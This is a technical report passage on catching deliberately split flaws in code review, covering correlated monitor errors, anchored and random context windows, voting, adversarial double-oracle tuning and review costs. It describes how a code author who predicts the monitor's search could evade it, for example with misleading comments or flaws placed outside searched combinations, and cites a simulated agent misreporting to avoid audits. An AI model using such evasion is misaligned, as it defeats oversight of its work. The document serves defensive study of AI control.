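Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost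 never have been unanimously wrong. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature barely changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly.

More accurate models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency across more than 350 older models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the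 same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

None of these tasks was code review, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The effective number also measures how much an average of the votes improves, while a defender who acts on any alarm needs the chance that every reviewer misses. For two reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula:

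p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two monitors each miss a quarter of the split flaws they could see. If their misses are independent, about 6% of these flaws escape both monitors, so adding the second monitor raises the detection rate from 75% to 94%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 17% escape both, and the detection rate rises only to 83%.

The formula also shows that accuracy can matter more than independence. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A defender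 choosing a second monitor should therefore measure how many known split flaws both monitors miss, rather than assume that a different company's model will miss different ones.

Hossain and colleagues found more independence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small models with public weights to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the weaker models made more errors.

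Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from code that rerunning a small model can find almost everything a stronger model reports. One GPT-5 mini scan of Pillow included 78% of the locations that the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reported, close to the 79% overlap between two GPT-5 mini scans. Ten GPT-5 mini scans covered at least 97% of GPT-5.5's list.

Using different ways to select code seems to have added more detections than using a second model. Wu and colleagues also tested BugStone-E2E on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, with 64 vulnerabilities that became public later. With GPT-5 mini, the scanner found 33 of them. A second model, Kimi K2.5, judged the same 6,099 places in the code and brought the total to 35. Three other review tools, which explore code in their own ways, brought it to 43, leaving 21 that none of the five set-ups found. These tools also used other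 models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Still, it fits the idea that reviewers who read the same selection of code miss many of the same flaws.

A monitor that isn't built on the author's own model is still worth including, because the author may find it harder to predict.

### When should an alarm count?

With several reviews, the defender needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The simplest is to flag the change if any review raises an alarm. The detection probabilities calculated so far assume this rule, but it also increases false alarms. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm follows the same formula as the chance of detection, with the false-alarm rate per window in place of d. At a rate of 1% per window, that chance rises from 19% for 21 anchored windows to 94% for 283 random ones. Keeping it below 5% for the 21 windows would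 require a rate of 0.24% per window. In Dong's measurements, the eight readings that caught 30.0% of the faulty programs also flagged 16.0% of correct ones. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

Voting is the usual way to reduce false alarms, and it works well when every pass covers the same material. Cursor, a coding tool, used voting in an early version of its code reviewer, Bugbot. According to the company's description, quoted in the Cursor forum post *Bug bot efficiency*, Bugbot made eight parallel passes over each change, with the diff in a different random order each time. It then combined similar reports, dropped any bug that only one pass had found, and had another model check the rest. Every pass covered the whole change, so a real bug had eight chances to get the two reports it needed.

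Cursor later replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that investigates anything suspicious. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary on the same forum, the share of reported bugs that developers fixed rose from about 52% to more than 70% across roughly 40 experiments. That rise reflects many changes, so it doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

*Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, June 2026) announced an option to review only the changes made since the last review. By default, Bugbot rereads the whole pull request after every edit. The option spares developers new complaints about code that has already passed. The default is safer for catching flaws split across edits, because an earlier edit may become harmful only in combination with the latest one.

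Bugbot's voting rule, which discards anything found only once, would fail badly if the context were redrawn for each review. When 21 anchored windows divide up a repository, only one contains both the order form and the invoice code. The monitor may recognize the flaw in that window, but it can't confirm it in the other 20, so the rule would discard it. Random windows have nearly the same problem. With 283 of them, a given pair of files has a 50% chance of appearing together at least once, but only a 15% chance of appearing together at least twice.

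The defender can avoid this by counting votes only from windows that contained every unit named in the alarm. If the monitor flags something in the changed file alone, the problem would have been visible in all 21 windows, so one flag out of 21 is weak evidence. If it flags the form and the invoice code together, only one window contained both, so the count is one out of one, which is full support so far but from a single vote.

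### Reviewing the flagged combination again

When a flagged combination has only one vote, the defender reviews its units together several more times and takes a vote across those extra reviews. Only flagged combinations need this second stage, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the whole set of windows.

Suppose the monitor recognizes 75% of flaws whose parts are in view, and the defender keeps an alarm if at least three of five extra reviews repeat it. If the reviews are independent, 90% of correct alarms survive the vote, and the overall detection rate for a two-part flaw with one part in the changed file is 67%. This is a little below the 75% from flagging on any alarm, but far above the nearly zero rate from voting across the original windows. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a flaw the monitor has already recognized once is probably easier to recognize than most.

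A majority is the wrong threshold for hard flaws, because the monitor misses them in most reviews and adding votes makes the majority more likely to miss them too. In Heelan's test, o3 found the Linux flaw in 8% of runs with the smaller prompt. At that rate, at least three of five reviews would flag the flaw less than 0.5% of the time, while at least one would flag it 34% of the time. The threshold should lie between the rate at which the monitor flags clean combinations and the rate at which it flags flawed ones, and the defender can estimate both on known examples. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of trusted examples, because the best rule depends on which errors the judges share. In their tests on eight new datasets, this procedure chose an ordinary majority every time, so a more complicated rule isn't always worth using.

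No threshold helps if the monitor flags safe and unsafe code equally often. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating agents on vulnerable code and on fixed code. In its most sensitive setting, the system flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable samples and 86 of 102 fixed ones (84.3%). With weighted voting, it flagged 37.7% of vulnerable samples and 35.3% of fixed ones. Voting reduced the number of alarms but did not make them a better guide to which code was vulnerable.

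False alarms may also survive the second stage. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 167 correct programs that a reviewer had wrongly rejected, and a second review rejected 139 of them (83%) again. These programs were short, self-contained functions, but if false alarms about combinations are as persistent, a vote over five plain reruns would remove very few of them.

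The second stage should therefore change the context around the flagged units. In the shop, the defender would keep the order form and the invoice code, replace the other 48 files with the code that those two rely on, and ask whether an order with a negative quantity can reach the invoice calculation. If an unrelated routine caused the alarm, removing that routine may clear it. If the flaw is real, a smaller and more relevant window should make it easier to recognize. A second model can cast some of the votes. Where the code can run, a test that places an order for −3 lamps would show whether the flaw is real more reliably than any vote.

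## Can a second model find the combinations worth reviewing?

Unrelated files fill most of the space in random windows. A search model first scans the whole codebase and picks out the units that might do harm together. A repository of 1,000 files contains about 166 million groups of three, so for flaws with three or more parts, some kind of search is probably the only practical way to get the parts into one window.

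No published system appears to run such a search against an author who knows about it. Tools that look for accidental flaws already contain most of the steps, though, and a defender could combine them like this:

1. Summarize every unit. The search model writes down what the unit does, what it takes for granted about its inputs and what it guarantees to other code.
2. Propose harms. The model reads the summaries side by side and looks for ways in which units could do damage together.
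3. Score each proposal by how plausible it is and how much damage it would do.
4. Build a window for each high scorer, with the full code of the units it names and the code they rely on.
5. Have the monitor review each window.
6. Feed the results back. A confirmed flaw is a reason to look for similar ones, and a dismissed proposal often shows that a summary was wrong.

In the shop, the summary of the invoice code would include the assumption that quantities are at least 1, and the summary of the order form would include the check that enforces it. When a change removes the check, the model can detect that the invoice code now relies on an assumption that no other unit guarantees, even if no call or import connects the two files.

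If each summary takes 100 tokens, all 1,000 take 100,000 tokens, about as much as one window of 50 full files. The search model can therefore process every combination at once, but only as summaries. If the summary of the invoice code leaves out the assumption about quantities, the model can't match that assumption with anything in the other summaries.

*Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test such assumptions. Whenever its agent judges a piece of code secure, it writes the assumption behind that verdict into the program as an assertion, a line that checks a condition while the program runs. A fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test inputs, then tries to make the assertion fail. If it fails, either the code has a vulnerability or the agent misunderstood the code, in which case the agent revises the assumption. On two benchmarks, the system found 34% to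 370% more bugs than two leading agent systems. In one example, a colour-management library has two records of the number of colour channels, which must agree. The code that relies on this agreement is in a different file from the code that should ensure it.

### Ranking files or ranking combinations

Most current systems rank single files. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used that model to search open-source projects for bugs. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents then worked down the list from the highest-rated files. Each agent took a different file, which also kept them from reporting the same bug hundreds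 of times. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug.

The shop's order form would probably get a high rating because it handles outside input, and an agent that started there could then open the invoice file. Agents do follow such leads. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar set-up, with one target file per job, that found a 15-year-old bug that depended on distant parts of the browser. But when a flaw comes from the interaction of two internal files that both look unimportant, each gets a low rating and perhaps no agent starts from either. A ranking of combinations could still put that pair near the top, because it scores what the files do together.

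Reading every file avoids the problem of low ratings, but a later filter can bring it back. In *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, summarized each file and then proposed possible memory errors in several passes. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to confirm the most promising proposals by constructing inputs that triggered the errors. The system found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects that had already gone through at least five years of automated testing. The average cost per project was about $12 for proposals and $31 for confirmation.

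Between the two stages, the system discards "caller-contract violations", cases where a function is safe only if its callers meet certain conditions. This is reasonable for Hou and colleagues, who wanted only errors that outside input could trigger through an existing test program. But the shop's flaw is close to this type, since the invoice code is safe only if other code keeps bad quantities out. A search for split flaws should keep these proposals and look for the code that breaks the condition.

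Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a memory error in Windows whose evidence was spread over six files. The company writes that "no single-file analysis sees it." The strongest clue was that one of those files handled the same situation correctly, so the agents could notice the missing step by comparison. A search model could do the same by grouping units that do the same job and examining why one of them does it differently.

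The system also found all 21 flaws that people had planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. This is among the published results closest to the case of an untrusted author, but the driver was an exercise for job interviews, and nobody had designed its flaws to get past this system.

Agents that have each read one file could also discuss what they found, which would avoid building a window for each combination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether groups of four agents could choose correctly between two options, such as two job candidates, when the facts all four knew favoured the wrong option and the deciding facts were divided among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, groups of other models only 17% to 36%, and a single agent with all the facts nearly every time. The task wasn't code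 review, but a split flaw also divides the deciding facts, so it seems safer to give one monitor the full code of every unit involved.

### Directed search in practice

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a more elaborate harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. Cloudflare used this harness to run Mythos Preview on its own code. The company had first pointed a single coding agent at a repository, and estimates that one session could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of 100,000 lines before the context filled up.

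In the harness, one agent maps the repository and writes a queue of narrow tasks, each pairing a type of attack with a hint about where to look. About fifty agents, called hunters, work on these tasks at once. A separate validator with a different prompt tries to disprove each finding and can't add findings of its own. Hunters also flag areas they touched but didn't cover well, and the harness returns those areas to the queue. Cloudflare added this pass because the model tended to drift towards types of attack that had already worked.

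The pass over poorly covered areas helps only where a hunter detects that its work is unfinished. It misses any area that no agent identified. A program that records which units have appeared together in a context window would find those gaps more reliably.

One stage does look at combinations. When the harness confirms a flaw in a shared library, it starts one agent for each repository that uses the library, to check whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from there. If it can, the result becomes a new task for the hunters. This is a good model for the feedback step, but it depends on a hunter first recognizing a flaw in the library, so it would not run if the library and the code that uses it each looked harmless. Cloudflare doesn't report what share of known flaws the harness finds.

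Anthropic compared assigned and free search, using Mythos Preview for both. In the assigned version, independent agents each searched an assigned part of 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In the free version, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

| | Assigned agents | Free group |
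|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 310,000 | about 100,000 |

The free group's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency came largely from being allowed to search outside the core directories, to which the assigned agents were restricted. Roughly half of the free group's findings were outside those directories. Within them, the two methods used comparable numbers of tokens per vulnerability.

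Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the free group missed nine of the 21 that the assigned agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic notes that the free group could search wherever it thought vulnerabilities were easiest to find. That is a good strategy for finding accidental flaws, which these projects presumably contained, but someone planting a flaw would rather put it in code that such a search won't cover.

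### How much does program structure help the search?

A search model could also start from a graph of the program's calls and data flows. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* tested this with DeepSec, the scanner whose fixed rules missed many files in the earlier comparison of security tools. The target was a production codebase whose vulnerabilities weren't public. Four models worked first with a minimal prompt, then with a carefully written prompt and a graph of the program. Each confirmed vulnerability scored 2 to 5 points, depending on its severity.

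| Model | Minimal prompt | Better prompt and graph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open model | 54 | 100.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-range open model | 118 | 160.5 | +36% |
| Composer 2.5, a strong low-cost model | 258.5 | 309 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, the frontier model in the test | 305.5 | 311.5 | +2% |

Weaker models gained more, but the graph accounts for less of the gain than it appears to in the table, because the prompt changed at the same time. With the better prompt alone, GLM-5.1 found an average of 71.5 vulnerabilities per run, and adding the graph cut this to 42. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 also found fewer with the graph, and only Gemma found more. These differences are uncertain because the study covers one main codebase with two runs per condition. A defender should probably improve the prompt first, then test whether a graph helps the model that does the searching.

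Across 24 combinations of model and agent software, the runs found 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs, and 38 of the 265 came from one model only. The total includes only vulnerabilities that at least one run found, so the best combination's true coverage is lower than 60.4%.

The models rejected some valid findings when they checked their own work. Not counting duplicates, the 24 combinations kept 3,979 valid findings and rejected 455, or about one in ten. Losses before review can be much larger. BugStone-E2E never showed its model 16 of the 21 known vulnerabilities in Pillow. A defender can measure both kinds of loss by sending a random sample of the rejected and low-scoring proposals to the monitor anyway.

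### What the search leaves out

An author with the same model and code can run the search in advance. The results won't be identical, but they may be close. Anthropic found that agents built on one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.

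The variation that remains gives little assurance, because the defender doesn't control it and can't say how small the least favoured combination's chance of being selected is. The defender can add variation by drawing proposals at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring. This makes combinations with middling scores more likely to be reviewed, but it doesn't help with combinations the model never proposes.

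The search model may also share blind spots with the monitor. Luo and colleagues say they used a fuzzer because a model that checks an agent's judgement "shares the same blind spots" and tends to overlook the same unusual cases. If one model does both jobs, it may fail to propose a flaw and then fail to recognize it when a random window shows it. Suppose the search proposes half of all split flaws, and the monitor recognizes 90% of those and 60% of the others. The monitor's average recognition rate is 75%, but the defender should assume 60% for flaws that only a random window would reveal. To measure the 60% rate, the defender needs test flaws that the search model has failed to propose.

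Using different models for the two jobs should help, although even models from different companies make many of the same errors. Microsoft's system uses disagreement among several models as evidence. If one model reports a problem and another can't refute it, the system treats the report as more credible. A search could use disagreement earlier, by giving a window to any combination that one model scores high and another scores low.

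The search model is also vulnerable because it reads text the author wrote. Names, comments and documentation all affect a summary, so a reassuring comment might lower a score without changing what the code does. A program can strip out comments and documentation before the model summarizes a unit. If the defender wants to keep them, the model can score each combination with and without them, and the defender can use the higher score. Summarizing each unit in its own session prevents text in one file from affecting the summary of another. None of this removes the author's influence completely, because the author also wrote the code.

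### Reserving windows for chance

A mixed policy gives some windows to the search and fills the rest at random. Let S be the chance that the search windows bring all the parts of a flaw together, and R the chance that the random windows do so when the search windows have not. The co-visibility probability for the whole set of windows is then

S + (1 − S) × R.

An author who can predict the search will choose a flaw for which S is zero, so only R remains. However good the search model is, the random share provides the only guarantee against such an author.

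Suppose someone changes one file in the 1,000-file repository and the defender can review only ten anchored windows, fewer than half of the 21 needed to show the changed file with every other file. The search model ranks the other 999 files by how likely each is to cause harm in combination with the changed file. Each search window includes the next 49 files in the ranking, and the random windows draw from the remaining files without repeats.

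| Search windows | Random windows | Files certain to appear | Chance that any other file appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 49% |
| 1 | 9 | top 49 | 46% |
| 5 | 5 | top 245 | 32% |
| 9 | 1 | top 441 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | top 490 | 0% |

The first search window lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points, while the tenth lowers it by nine, to zero. The figures in the last column hold for any ranking, even if the author's comments have distorted it.

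The first search window may also provide most of the benefit. Suppose the second part of an accidental flaw is among the ranking's top 49 files 60% of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other file. One search window and nine random ones would then show both parts 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ten random windows. Ten search windows would also show both parts 79% of the time, but would not protect against an author who can predict the ranking. A real ranking would probably be somewhat useful below the top 49, so the best mix might include two or three search windows.

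Random windows that skip the top-rated files never show a top-rated file together with a lower-rated one. If a three-part flaw is split across the changed file, a top-rated file and a lower-rated file, no random window contains all three. The defender can fix this by drawing the random windows from all 999 files. With nine random windows, this lowers the guarantee for two-part flaws from 46% to 44% and raises the guarantee for three-part flaws from zero to about 2%. That is still very low, so for flaws with many parts the defender depends mainly on the search, which has no guarantee.

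### Practising against a simulated author

The defender's policy has many settings, such as the search model, how strictly it filters proposals and how many windows it gets. One way to choose them is to simulate an author who knows the policy and picks, from a collection of test flaws, the one most likely to pass. Measuring every policy against every flaw could take a very long time, but the double-oracle method, introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), often needs only a small part of those measurements.

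Their problem was a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary decides where to put sensors. The method starts with a short list of options for each side and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the options on its list. The solution gives each side a mixed strategy.
2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's current mixed strategy, this time considering every possible option.
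3. Add both responses to the lists and solve the game again. Stop when neither response is new.

Each round also gives an upper limit on how far the defender is from the best possible result. In code review, the defender's current mix guarantees the detection rate it achieves against the author's best response. No policy can guarantee more than the detection rate of the defender's best response to the author's current mix. The defender can stop when these two rates are close enough. McMahan and colleagues prove that the method always reaches an equilibrium, although it may have to list every option first. One version of the robot problem took 18 seconds with this method, compared with nearly two and a half hours when solved directly.

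In the four-unit shop, the method would have to list all six pairs, because the best policy uses every one of them. It is therefore a poor way to rediscover the uniform draw, but it can be useful for comparing search policies. Suppose the defender has ten anchored windows, the monitor recognizes every flaw it sees, and tests give these detection rates:

| Policy | Flaws linked by shared data | Flaws linked by timing | Flaws neither search model proposes |
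|---|---|---|---|
| Search model A | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Search model B | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Random windows | 49% | 49% | 49% |

When the method starts with model A and flaws linked by shared data, the simulated author's best response is a flaw that neither model proposes. The defender's best response is then random windows. The method stops there with a guarantee of 49%, without ever adding model B to the defender's list.

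Now suppose the simulated author can't find the flaws in the last column. It switches to flaws linked by timing, and the defender responds by adding model B. The method then stops with a mixture of the two search models that appears to guarantee 55%, but the true figure is zero against a real author who finds the flaws in the last column.

This risk is hard to avoid, because the proof requires exact best responses. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies the method to attacks on computer networks, where finding an exact best response is intractable, so it trains approximate ones by reinforcement learning. A simulated code author's responses would also be approximate. The defender should therefore fix the random share in advance and let the method tune only the rest. Using several different models as the author also helps,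 as does keeping some test flaws out of the tuning for a final check.

When the simulated author was exact, the method removed the search models because it optimizes only for the worst case. Search is worth using when some flaws are accidental or some authors can't predict it. To include those cases, the defender can have the simulated author choose only some of the test flaws and draw the rest from a record of past accidental flaws.

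## What does detection cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Review uses tokens, delays merging, and takes up people's time with false alarms. Suppose the defender of the 1,000-file repository allows 100 windows of 100,000 tokens for each change. The monitor then reads 10 million tokens, five times the length of the repository. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and conclusions per window, it also produces 500,000 output tokens, each of which costs five times as much as an input token.

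*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's top model, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists prices for its cheaper models.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 100 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model | $1 / $5 | $12.50 |

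Companies already pay close to these amounts. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a commercial service in which several agents examine a change and the surrounding code, at an average of $15 to $25 per review. Reviewing again after every edit multiplies the cost by the number of edits.

Caching makes rereading the same windows much cheaper than drawing new ones. One anchored round, which shows the changed file with every other file, takes 21 windows and about 2 million tokens. With Opus 5.5, four rounds with newly drawn windows cost about $33 in input. Storing the first round's windows and rereading them three times costs about $11, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread stored text. The rereading has to start within five minutes and repeat the text exactly, so the defender loses the benefit of varied context.

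Token use also varies with how easy the existing code is to maintain. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 465 pull requests written by AI agents and found that each extra point on a maintainability score was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for reviewing and fixing a change.

Delay depends mostly on whether the windows run in parallel. Claude Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to begin its answer at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At that speed, 100 windows would take more than six hours one after another, but might take several minutes in parallel. Anthropic reports an average of 20 minutes for its deployed reviewer, and Smale, Volkov and Zhao report in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster* that 90% of Bugbot's runs finish in under three minutes.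 Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, but these don't return results immediately, so they suit checks on merged code better than checks that hold up a developer.

An extra review pass doesn't always improve results. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), adding a review pass to a coding task cost $0.12 to $0.25 and took 29 to 74 seconds. The share of tasks that passed their tests rose by 13 to 18 percentage points when GPT-5.5 had written the code, but stayed the same or fell by 8.6 points when Claude Opus 4.7 had written it.

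The defender can also limit how much the monitor reasons. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. But as the reviewer's token budget shrank, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, so cutting reasoning is risky when the author is an AI.

### What smaller contexts save

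The largest measured savings come from showing the monitor less code. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, an older model, on 250 malicious code samples in five programming languages. The model received each sample as a whole repository, as the files containing sensitive operations (such as running commands or sending data), or as a short slice cut out by hand.

| Context | Samples too long for the model | Missed, among those that fit | Tokens | Cost |
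|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% | 39.7 million | $10.72 |
| Files with sensitive operations | 9.6% | 3.4% | 8.2 million | $2.21 |
| Slice | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9 million | $0.25 |

If samples that didn't fit count as misses, the model caught just over 70% with the whole repository, about 87% with the files and more than 99% with the slices. The slices had a big advantage because whoever cut them already knew where the malicious code was. The test also contained no harmless code, so it doesn't measure how context affects false alarms.

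MalTotal, the finished system, cuts its slices automatically by finding sensitive operations and following calls and data backwards from them. On 2,168 repositories, reading every source file would have cost $86.25, only the suspicious files $31.87, and the slices $5.19. Slicing also improved detection. In Python, the system found 96.9% of malicious packages with slicing and 91.2% when it read the suspicious files whole.

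This trade-off is very good for the malware MalTotal looks for. But in the online shop, neither removing a quantity check nor multiplying quantity by price is a sensitive operation. A slicer that starts from sensitive operations might never select either file, and an author who knows the list of those operations can check this beforehand. The defender can use the money saved by slicing to examine windows chosen in other ways.

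### One hundred windows, five policies

Assume that a flaw has two parts and that the monitor recognizes it in 50% of the windows that contain both. The author knows the selection policy but not which windows will be drawn.

A fixed list of 100 windows contains at most 122,500 of the repository's 499,500 pairs of files, or 24.5%. An informed author uses one of the others, so the guarantee is zero. With 100 independent random windows, each has a 0.245% chance of containing both parts and half that chance of producing a detection, which gives

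1 − (1 − 0.00245 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 11.5%.

Anchored sampling completes four full rounds in 84 windows. If one of the flaw's two parts is in the changed file, each round shows both parts together once. The monitor misses the flaw all four times with probability 0.5⁴, so it detects the flaw 93.8% of the time.

If a search model chooses 80 windows and the author can predict all of them, the remaining 20 random windows guarantee a detection rate of only 2.4%. Anchoring those 20 windows on the changed file and dividing the other files among them without repeats raises the guaranteed rate to 49%, because the windows then show the changed file with 980 of the other 999 files.

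The table also includes results under different assumptions. The fourth column assumes that the monitor always recognizes half of all flaws and never recognizes the rest. The anchored rows assume that one part is in the changed file.

| Policy | Base case | Recognition rate of 25% | Same flaws always missed | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fixed windows | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 random windows | 11.5% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
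| Four anchored rounds | 93.8% | 68.4% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| 80 predictable, 20 random | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 80 predictable, 20 anchored | 49.0% | 24.5% | 49.0% | 2.4% |

The policies rank the same in every column, but the 94% depends on the monitor getting four independent chances to recognize a flaw. If its recognition rate were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across flaws, four rounds would detect 80% of them. If it always missed the same flaws, the last three rounds would detect no additional ones.

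The 94% also depends on the changed file containing one of the parts. If both parts are in other files, the four rounds detect only about 9%. Using the 16 spare windows for random draws without an anchor raises this to about 11%, close to the rate for a policy that uses the whole budget on random windows.

No policy in the table guarantees a 10% chance of detecting a three-part flaw. A search model that brought the parts together 60% of the time would detect 30% of such flaws at the base recognition rate, as long as the author couldn't predict the model's choices.

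The value of each extra anchored round falls quickly. In the base case, the first adds 50 percentage points to the guarantee, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth about 6. A defender who stops after two rounds has a 75% guarantee and 58 windows left for search, random draws or a different monitor.

A related experiment suggests how much of a budget to keep out of the code author's influence. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports which parts of its input affected its answer, and a verifier that can check only some of the report. When the verifier checked mainly what the model called important, a simulated agent that maximized its score reported only 63% of factors truthfully, calling the rest unimportant to avoid being checked. Assigning 10% of the checks without regard to the report raised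 truthful reporting to about 98%.

A search model that reads the author's code and comments has the same weakness as that verifier. However, a 10% reserve is probably too small for code review. In the experiment, the reserve only had to make misreporting unprofitable. In the base case, ten anchored windows out of 100 would detect about 25% of two-part flaws, and an author might accept that risk.

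### The cost of false alarms

If a monitor checks 100 windows per change with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, it raises one false alarm per change on average. A company with 10,000 changes a week would have about 10,000 false alarms to check each week.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) reports that developers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a rule-based bug finder, and that more than 76% of the alarms are false. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 alarms a week would take 2,500 hours, or about 62 people working full time. At $100 an hour, this would cost $250,000 a week, the same as the token bill with Sonnet 5.5.

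When token costs are low, people's time can account for most of the total cost. MalTotal scanned 120,000 repositories for $338 and reported 1,553 of them. Experts examined them all and rejected 502 as false alarms. At Tencent's pace of about 10 to 20 minutes per report, reading each report once would take 260 to 520 hours, and Zhao and colleagues had two people review each one.

A model can do some of the checking. Du and colleagues found that combining a language model with program analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alarms and kept most of the real ones. The methods they tested cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per alarm. Removing 95% of the 10,000 alarms would leave 500 to check, which would take about 125 hours. But the tests covered only three common types of bug, including division by zero. A false alarm about how two distant files interact may be much harder to dismiss.

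Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a finding is worth reporting. Its expected value is

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where each C is an amount saved or lost. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a deliberate flaw, and the monitor detects it 94% of the time among 10,000 false alarms. If checking an alarm costs $25 and a false one does another $25 of damage by interrupting someone, reporting every alarm pays off only if catching the flaw saves more than about $530,000. With 95% of the false alarms removed, the figure is about $27,000. Accidental bugs found along the way would lower both.

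Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss a few more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. A company worried about sabotage could reasonably accept more false alarms, but only as many alarms in total as its staff can check. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital whose record system raised more than 30,000 alerts every working day, far more than its privacy staff could investigate. In the paper's model, an attack that triggers an alert is caught only if someone examines that alert. If the company's staff can check 2,000 of the 10,000 alarms, picked at random, a detection rate of 94% falls to 19%. If they instead picked alarms by a fixed, known priority, an author could aim for the ones that nobody reads, so Yan and colleagues randomize the priorities.

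### Many attempts and late discoveries

A defender with a low detection rate can still catch an author who keeps inserting flaws. If each flaw has a 5% chance of detection, the defender has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching at least one of 20. One detection is evidence about everything the author wrote, so the defender should then recheck the rest.

The 64% is reassuring only if the author needs many flaws to succeed. An author who needs only one has a 95% chance of getting it through on the first try. On average, (1 − d)/d flaws pass before the first detection, where d is the probability of detecting each one. That is 19 flaws when d is 5%, about 7.7 when it is 11.5%, and about 0.07 when it is 93.8%. The 64% and these averages assume that reviews are independent.

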